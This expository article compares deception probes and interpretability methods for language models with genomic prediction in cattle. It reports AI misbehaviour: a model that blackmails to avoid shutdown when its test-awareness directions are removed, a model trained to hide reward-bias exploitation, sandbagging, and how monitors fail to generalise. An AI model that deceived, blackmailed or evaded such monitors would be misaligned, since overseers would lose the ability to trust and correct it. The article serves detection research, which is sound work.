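Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, to see which choices affect performance. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

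Because the statements have a small effect, success on a new subject is weak evidence that a probe generalizes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about history had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But the lies all had the same format, and *Rift* concedes that the probe may have learned the template.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma wrote itself. The probe trained on the original instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. It was near chance for sandbagging (0.518) and worse than chance (0.374) on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise assert. The researchers also wrote 16 new pairs for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffs, forgeries and white lies, and further pairs that worded the honest and dishonest instructions differently.

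| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is optimistic, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe written for that kind beat the original in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but often doesn't pick out the best probe.

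They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but some of the probes' mistakes suggest a different explanation. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. The original probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be closer to detecting disobedience.

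### Changing the style

Kumar tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. The probes were fitted on factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. On new questions in the same format, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four sizes. Kumar then added an instruction to reply in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a five-year-old. For the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the average AUROC fell to 0.485.

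Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data gave an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four (0.979 for the model with 4 billion weights). Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure.

The results for the largest model support a weaker conclusion. The collapse occurred with a probe on layer 27, while the experiment with varied styles used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the varied styles had an average AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles, and adding them to the training raised it by only 0.062. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. The varied examples helped most with sarcasm, where AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

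### Giving both answers the same instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for particular correlates that probes might be using. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most existing probes separated the true replies from the false ones well. But the instruction about which role to play could separate them on its own, because every false reply came from a character.

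The researchers therefore inserted both replies after the character's instruction. They also built a test that separates truth from obedience. For example, when the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the reply "(13)" is correct but disobeys the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys it. The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true replies as more honest.

| Training data | Each reply with its own instruction | Both with the character's instruction | Truth against obedience |
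|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (2025 probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play stories (2025 probe) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Some of its training examples contain an instruction to answer incorrectly, followed by both the correct and the incorrect reply. The correct reply disobeys the instruction, so these examples separate truth from obedience, as the recombinant calf separated markers A and B.

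The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because the training data targeted that correlate. The 0.976 is better evidence because the character prompts were new. But removing known correlates may leave others. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on this test and two similar ones, but it scored only 0.171 when both replies had the character's instruction.

### Lies that a model wrote itself

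Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote, divided into seven datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on instruction pairs do little better than guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold flags 1% of ordinary replies. When they set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest replies, an instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 32% of the lies on average.

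In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed it does. The benchmark's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12 with activations from layer 20. A probe trained the same way had an AUROC of 0.936 with activations from layer 40, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold set on ordinary chat.

Even the AUROC of 0.936 is only slightly higher than a rule could reach without reading any activations. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so flagging every denial would give an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the replies along 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5% reached at least 0.926.

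They therefore compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.779, somewhat above the 0.733 that the highest-scoring random directions reached. Some information about lying may remain when the wording is fixed, but the lies and the honest replies were still answers to different questions.

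The same type of probe did much better on another collection of Llama's replies, from the UK AI Security Institute. It separated 1,730 lies from 498 honest replies with an AUROC of 0.971. Performance depends so much on the dataset that a benchmark average can be as misleading as a single good result.

### Restricting the directions a probe can use

Many directions can separate the training examples, so one remedy is to limit which directions the probe can use. Mahadik and Skapars had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions in which these averages differed. A probe fitted on the top three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than one fitted on the full activations.

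The advantage didn't carry over to a larger model. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes on the top three directions averaged an AUROC of 0.639 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. They then added ten characters who truthfully or falsely deny knowledge, or plainly state what they know, and used the difference between the average deceptive and honest characters as the probe. This new probe reached 0.916 on Llama but only 0.453 on Qwen 2.5 72B, where ordinary probes reached 0.559. It scored 0.721 on Llama's identical denials, no better than the best random directions.

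To detect when a denial is a lie, Al Zami and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge instead. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then inserted the same denials after both sets. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave a "knowledge direction". The table compares its AUROC on similarly worded denials with the threshold for the top 2.5% of random directions.

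| Model | Knowledge direction | Luckiest random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B (34 lies) | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, searched the ordinary training data for directions that transfer. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's activations to their 100 main directions of variation and fitted probes on role-play stories. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on one insider-trading dataset and 0.606 on sandbagging. Keeping only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, with the weights still fitted on the stories, raised these to about 0.93 and 0.83.

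Choosing those directions required labelled examples of the new deception, which a monitor wouldn't normally have, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. The 19 directions with the top rating gave AUROCs of 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging. The role-play activations already contained the useful information, but the role-play labels alone weren't enough to identify which directions would generalise.

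### Many directions that predict deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted how many directions can predict deception. They had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and fitted a probe to separate the two. They then removed the probe's direction w from every list of activations,

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

and fitted a new probe to what remained, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. It took about 20 rounds for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 for two larger models.

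This doesn't mean that a model has 100 kinds of deception or mechanisms for it. Suppose activation A is d + n and activation B is n, where d is +1 for a deceptive reply and −1 for an honest one, and n is unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The best probe is A − B, which equals d and makes no mistakes. Removing that direction leaves A + B, which equals d + 2n and still classifies 69% of replies correctly. The procedure would count two deception directions although there is only one signal. Similarly, if a breeder deleted the best marker beside *DGAT1*, the neighbouring markers would still predict milk fat.

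Kumar also claims that deception is not a single direction, because a probe on the activations' main direction of variation had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. With five directions, the AUROC was above 0.90 for every model. But the full linear probe, which had an AUROC of at least 0.998, also uses a single direction. The result supports only the much weaker claim that deception isn't the largest source of variation in the activations.

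### Narrow training data or several kinds of deception

Kumar and von Klinski and colleagues put much of the blame for probe failures on narrow training data. If they are right, a developer should train one probe on more varied examples. Natarajan and colleagues instead think that deception is several different things and that no single probe will detect them all, so a developer would need to decide which kinds matter most and fit a probe for each.

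Much of the evidence fits both views. Kumar's styles changed how the model phrased a false answer, but the model was always instructed to answer falsely. So good results on new styles don't show that varied data would help with a new kind of deception. Kumar's probes did poorly when tested on a different kind of deception from the one they were fitted on. On the largest model, a probe fitted on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK.

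Natarajan and colleagues chose their universal probe from a set of probes, each fitted on one instruction pair. Its gain of only 0.032 is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe fitted on many kinds of deception at once would perform.

Al Zami and colleagues come closer to the right comparison. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Probes fitted on five datasets together scored 0.850 on the sixth, or 0.915 when denials of knowledge were excluded. More varied data therefore closed about half of the gap, and much of the remainder came from false denials of knowledge, an unusual kind of lie. This favours the narrow-data explanation for most of the datasets, but not for the denials.

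A third possibility is that deception can be detected only from combinations of activations that a weighted sum can't express. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests this by comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones. In Kumar's data, a neural network had almost no advantage over a linear probe, but the linear probe was already close to perfect.

### Deciding what counts as deception

All these comparisons depend on the labels. Kumar labelled a reply deceptive if the model had been told to answer falsely. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of those replies contained the correct answer anyway. The figure for the largest model was 38%.

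A detector that responded only to false answers would score those failed lies like honest replies and rank them correctly only half the time. Even if it were perfect otherwise, its AUROC could be no higher than

0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81

The probe had an AUROC of 1.000, and it scored successful and failed lies almost identically. It must therefore have detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the false answer. (The count of failed lies is itself rough. One reply correctly set the musical *South Pacific* during "World War II", and the automatic check counted it as a lie because the answer key had "WWII".)

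Al Zami et al. and von Klinski et al. use a stricter definition, in which a model lies if it contradicts the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. To find these consistent answers, von Klinski et al. asked each question five times under a neutral instruction. The definition distinguishes lies from honest mistakes, but it treats consistent answers as beliefs. Boxo et al. doubt that models are consistent enough to have intentions, and say that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

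Researchers also disagree about role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie when a model asked to play a flat-earther replies that the Earth is flat, because the reply could leave a reader with the same false belief whatever the model's reason for giving it. Natarajan and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags fiction or harmless role-play. Flagging the flat-earther reply would therefore raise a probe's measured accuracy in the first study and lower it in the second.

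Some datasets leave out such cases. Yoo and Skapars used labels from GPT-4o, another language model, and dropped every reply it labeled ambiguous. Their AUROCs therefore measure performance only on the clear cases, but a monitor in use would have to score the ambiguous ones too.

Examples of the deception that most worries developers are also the hardest to collect. Kumar looked for cases of sandbagging in which a model answered a question correctly when asked to be honest and incorrectly when asked to underperform. Kumar tested four models on up to 2,000 questions each, and none produced more than one such case. Kumar notes that existing benchmarks for deception probes instruct models to deceive, so it is unknown how well the probes would detect a model that deceived without being told to.

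## Whether mechanistic analysis of a model does better than a probe

When a deception probe fails, it is hard to tell why from its thousands of weights. Mechanistic analysis tries to break a model into parts that a person can name and to show how those parts produce an answer. With such a description, a developer might notice, before testing on a new dataset, that a detector responds to role-play.

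In the main comparisons from 2025, mechanistic analysis of a model did not produce better detectors than probes, although it has shown how models reach some of their answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model's neurons, its basic computing units, are hard to interpret because many of them take part in several unrelated computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

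A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small extra network that converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents or features, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

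so the SAE has to describe each input with few latents. It uses no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent responds to, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it most. The penalty resembles the assumption in BayesB that most markers have no effect, but here the assumption is that most features are absent from any one text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For example, to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", they ran the training sentences through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They kept the eight latents whose average activation differed most between sentences with the phrase and sentences without it. One language model described these latents and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. The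 highest-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest-ranked to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

An ordinary probe could rely on something equally irrelevant without anyone noticing. Here the researchers could remove it by keeping only the top latent, which raised AUROC on sentences in a different language by 0.024. The same procedure raised AUROC by 0.052 on a dataset about logical entailment. It did not work for a third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, which seemed to need all eight latents.

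### Detection with and without latents

The full study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the AUROC on separate test data improved. Choosing on validation data prevents the SAE probes from looking better just because the researchers picked the best of many on the test examples.

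| Setting | Training data | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Changed inputs | Ordinary, but tested on altered text | Often worse |

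In the ordinary setting, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly, presumably because some of those probes had done well on the validation data by luck. In the last two settings, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes several promising results for SAEs that disappeared once the researchers found a stronger ordinary method to use as the baseline.

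In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when the user added a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They fitted the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

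An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental differences between the datasets that a probe with thousands of weights could exploit. To see whether the SAE was losing information, they fitted linear probes on its reconstruction ĥ instead of h. Performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for new prompts.

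The DeepMind team cites similar results from Apollo Research, where linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. It also cites one exception, a study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes did slightly better because they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling did not consistently beat ordinary probes that also read the whole prompt. After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

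### The comparison with causal genes

These results resemble the small gains from causal genes in cattle, where the markers already captured most of what the causal variants could add. Similarly, latents can add almost nothing to a probe that already has an AUROC of 0.999.

The reasons are partly different, however. Sequencing an animal adds data that the chip missed. An SAE calculates its latents from the same activations that the probe uses, so the latents add no information about harmful intent. They can help only by guiding the fit towards better weights, so they are more like functional annotation than a newly sequenced variant.

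The two fields also differ on transfer. Likely causal variants were most useful between breeds, where ordinary markers failed. Latents did worse than the ordinary probe in the corresponding test, a new kind of jailbreak. Neither study had established that its latents caused the model's behaviour, so this result doesn't show that causal features transfer badly in language models. The researchers chose the latents by their association with the labels, much as breeders preselect markers. K232A, the variant in *DGAT1*, became a credible cause of fatty milk only after experiments in cells.

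Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the latents' failure and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns in the data as well as it represents the real signal, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the signal.

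### Intervening on activations

A language model is much easier to experiment on than a cow. A researcher can add a direction w to the activations at some layer,

h′ = h + αw

and let the remaining layers run, which researchers call steering. They can also delete the direction, or exchange one direction for another. Any change in the output is then an effect of the change in activations.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested directions that they calculated without labels. They wanted one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, pointing towards activations that make the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would change those at the last layer, and averaged this over positions in 1,000 prompts:

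J = average of ∂h_last/∂h

The method, called the Jacobian lens, finds the directions by multiplying J by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep a concept's general tendency to come up in the output and remove what is specific to its use in any one prompt.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly at intermediate layers. The researchers measured how much of the activations lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6.

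They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. When they replaced that step with a random alternative from the same category, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the alternative in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

Such a swap could succeed merely because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the answers directly for comparison. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had calculated the answer.

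### Predicting and steering are different

A direction can predict a property without affecting the output. Suppose activations A and B are both +1 when a reply is deceptive and −1 when it is honest. A third activation, C, is zero in every labelled example. The later layers ignore A and output B + C.

A alone predicts deception perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. C predicts nothing because it never varies, yet raising it to 2 changes the output for an honest reply from −1 to +1. A penalised probe would give A and B equal weights and C none. Steering along the probe's direction by adding 2 to both A and B would also change the output from −1 to +1, but it wouldn't show that only B caused the change, or how the later layers processed B. Steering can therefore establish a causal effect without revealing the mechanism, as editing the *polled* allele would.

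Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.5. For each unstated concept in 90 questions, they built an ordinary probe from the difference between average activations. They then split the probe's direction into a part that 25 of the token directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

| Part of the probe swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
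|---|---|
| Reproducible from token directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's token directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the direction therefore had little effect of its own. That part worked in 28% of trials mainly because later layers used it to recreate the concept along the token directions. A researcher who steered with the whole probe would have learned that the probe had a causal effect, but not that a small part of it was responsible.

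The effect of a direction also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings about equally often in four tasks. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named French as the passage's language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Reading the direction would have predicted the language in all four tasks, although swapping it affected only two.

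The model must have used some other representation of the language to continue the text. A failed intervention on one direction is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using a property at all. An intervention can also fail because the change is too small. In a separate test with 192 swaps, doubling the strength increased successes from 76 to 101.

The opposite case, steering without predicting, is easier to produce. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the direction for "lightning" while the model read a prompt about implanted thoughts, and the model later reported detecting a thought about lightning. The model had no such thought for the direction to predict until the researchers inserted it.

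### Tracing an answer through the network

We can know that "spider" affects the answer without knowing the steps between them. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for those steps by calculating how features influence each other.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from its features. They then replace the MLP layers with these features to get a "replacement model" with more interpretable parts.

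The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add back its errors and fix the attention layers' behaviour as it was in the original. The model's calculation then reduces to sums of contributions between features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the weight connecting them. If one feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has 2 and 0.4, they add 1.5 and 0.8 to the input of the feature they feed into. The full network of contributions is called an attribution graph and can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove those that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

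Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "say a capital" left the Texas features mostly unchanged, but the model no longer output a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento".

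This is close to the account that the Sydney sentence would need, because it identifies the parts, gives their order and correctly predicts what happens when one of them changes. A probe for Texas could have shown that the model represented the state, and steering with the probe might also have produced "Sacramento", but neither would have shown that the "capital" features contributed separately.

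Using the method, the researchers also found planning in rhymed verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. A probe might have predicted "rabbit" from the activations there without showing that they influenced the choice.

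Gurnee and colleagues extended the result with another couplet, in which the model planned to end on "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When they replaced the planned word with "light", the model wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the preceding word.

### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have thought of and labelled. The Jacobian lens instead ranks the whole vocabulary, so they can use it to find properties to investigate.

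Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. While the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". In its written reasoning, the model called the scenario a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing. After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

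This suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. In most runs, though, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Deleting 28 directions may also have disturbed the model in other ways. A probe for test awareness could have supported the same kind of experiment, but someone would first have had to suspect that test awareness mattered.

The lens also revealed signs of a hidden objective in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its own reward system and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for differences between layers. This comparison doesn't show how a trained probe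 would have done. The researchers also knew the hidden objective when they chose which words to count, so the test was easier than a real audit.

### Incomplete mechanisms and unexplained failures

Mechanistic accounts need checking too. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Although the Dallas and rabbit examples are good evidence that such mechanisms exist, they are therefore poor evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

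The replacement model is another weak point. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was correct with high confidence. Adding back the errors makes the outputs agree exactly on a given prompt, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways. Their original graphs also didn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for this a few months later.

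When researchers check the graph by changing a feature in the original model, they fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so the change's effects on other features before that layer have to agree with the graph. That agreement is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not fix in advance.

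The Jacobian lens also has gaps. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the researchers can't make sense of some readings. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the directions that the lens reads, as happened when the model continued a Spanish passage, so a reading that shows nothing harmful doesn't prove that a model has no harmful plan.

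A probe provides no explanation of the model that could be wrong, but without one, its failures are harder to notice. In an early version of the DeepMind study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. A linear probe could have learned the same rule and scored perfectly on held-out examples. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem without the latents, except by reading through the data.

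They corrected the datasets before the final comparison, so the linear probe's score of 0.999 was partly due to the SAE that it outperformed. The SAE may not have been necessary for finding the flaws, however, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones in other datasets by running a linear probe on ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest.

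## How the predictors are checked in use and what trust that supports

Breeders and AI developers rarely have a mechanistic account of the predictors they use, so they rely on testing the predictions. Such testing is routine in dairy cattle, partly because countries sell each other semen. A country that overrates its young bulls distorts comparisons with bulls from other countries. Interbull, the organisation that compares dairy bulls across countries, therefore has a standard test for national genomic evaluations.

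### Hiding four years of records

Mäntysaari, Liu and VanRaden (2010), in *Interbull Validation Test for Genomic Evaluations*, set out the procedure. A country deletes its last four years of records, reruns the evaluation on the rest, and takes the predictions for bulls that had no daughters at that point. It then fits a line to what happened later:

y = b₀ + b₁ĝ + e

Here ĝ is a bull's earlier genomic prediction and y is his daughters' later performance, adjusted for influences such as their mothers and herds. Each bull needs the equivalent of more than 20 daughters, and bulls with more daughters are given more weight.

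If the predictions are right on average, b₀ is 0. If they also have the right spread, the slope b₁ is 1. A slope of 0.8 means that bulls predicted to differ by 100 kg of milk actually differ by 80 kg. Breeders call such predictions inflated, and the highest-ranked bulls will tend to do worse than predicted. The American Holsteins that differed by 8.7 kg of protein for every 10 kg predicted had a slope of 0.87. The genomic predictions also have to explain notably more of the variation in y than pedigree predictions do.

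Some countries cannot rerun their old evaluations, so they estimate the marker effects from today's evaluations of the older bulls. Mäntysaari and colleagues allow this but warn that it doesn't measure the true accuracy, because today's evaluations include daughters' records that didn't exist four years earlier.

A low slope can also come from the choice of bulls. Suppose a country genotypes only bulls whose daughters turned out well. Among the bulls with poor predictions, the ones left are mostly those that did better than predicted, and this flattens the line. Mäntysaari and colleagues calculate the slope to expect as

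β = (1 − k)/(1 − kR²)

where R² is the share of variation that the predictions would explain without this selection, and k is the share of the variance in the bulls' evaluations that the selection removes. In their example, the worst quarter of the bulls have no genotypes, which makes k about 0.47. With a true R² of 0.65, the expected slope is 0.77 and the observed R² falls to 0.50. A country with sound predictions could therefore appear to have badly inflated ones. The test allows for this by comparing the slope with β instead of 1, and accepts it if the difference is less than two standard errors.

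β is itself an estimate, and it depends on knowing which bulls are missing. WHFF's *2012 International Genomic Evaluation Summary* (2023) concluded that the test works as expected, but it also found that the expected slope is sensitive to which bulls a country genotypes and which it uses for validation.

### Comparing two evaluations of the same animals

Interbull's test needs bulls with many daughters, and most livestock don't have comparable records. *Reliability of genomic evaluation for egg quality traits in layers* notes that nobody knows the true breeding values in a real dataset, and that its hens and cockerels had too few offspring to approximate them.

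In *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, Legarra and Reverter (2018) proposed a method for such cases that compares two evaluations of the same animals, one using only the older records (û_p, for "partial") and one using all records (û_w, for "whole").

| Statistic | Calculation | Value expected from a sound evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean of û_p − mean of û_w | 0 |
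| Slope | cov(û_w, û_p)/var(û_p) | 1 |
| Correlation | Correlation of û_p with û_w | Accuracy of û_p divided by accuracy of û_w |

The expected slope is 1 because a sound evaluation has already made full use of the old records. Any change the new records make to the predictions should then be uncorrelated with the old predictions, so the covariance between the two evaluations equals the variance of the first.

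Suppose three bulls had predictions of 100, 200 and 300 kg, and the new records change these to 110, 190 and 270 kg. The old predictions were 10 kg too high on average. The slope of the new predictions on the old ones is 0.8, so the old ones exaggerated the differences between bulls. The correlation is 1, so the ranking was right. In a larger group, a correlation of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9 for the new evaluation would imply an accuracy of 0.72 for the old one.

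In 2,111 Brahman beef cattle, these statistics agreed very well with a direct comparison of predictions and later records. But both evaluations come from the same model, so an error in the model can affect both. In the earlier example of a non-heritable disease corrected for milk yield, more records would only make the false genetic signal more precise, and the slope could be exactly 1 even though the breeder was selecting for the wrong thing.

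### Correcting the evaluations

Checks of this kind have changed the evaluations. Legarra and Reverter recount that early genomic evaluations overpredicted the young bulls with the highest scores, as their daughters' performance later showed. This overprediction matters most when a breeder compares young bulls with older ones that already have daughters, because it favours the young ones.

In early 2010, USDA began assigning 90% of the genetic variation to the markers and the other 10% to effects that follow the pedigree. The change hardly affected bulls with daughters, but it narrowed the spread of predictions for younger animals and improved the regression of later evaluations on earlier ones. USDA also reset its published reliabilities to match those it had observed in a test.

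New records also correct mistakes about individual bulls. Once a bull's daughters start producing milk, their records enter the next evaluation and gradually replace the prediction from his markers. Breeders can stop using a bull that disappoints, and his daughters' records improve the estimates of marker effects for the next generation of calves. Strong selection on a score can also weaken its link to the outcome, so a predictor needs to be tested again in each generation. Legarra and Reverter describe evaluation models as simplifications that usually hold only in the short run and in closely related populations.

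### A probe that screens requests to Gemini

The best-documented checks on a probe for practical use come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble those of security professionals and even ordinary programmers. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

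Using a language model to classify every request could double the cost of running the service if the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe uses activations that the monitored model computes anyway, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

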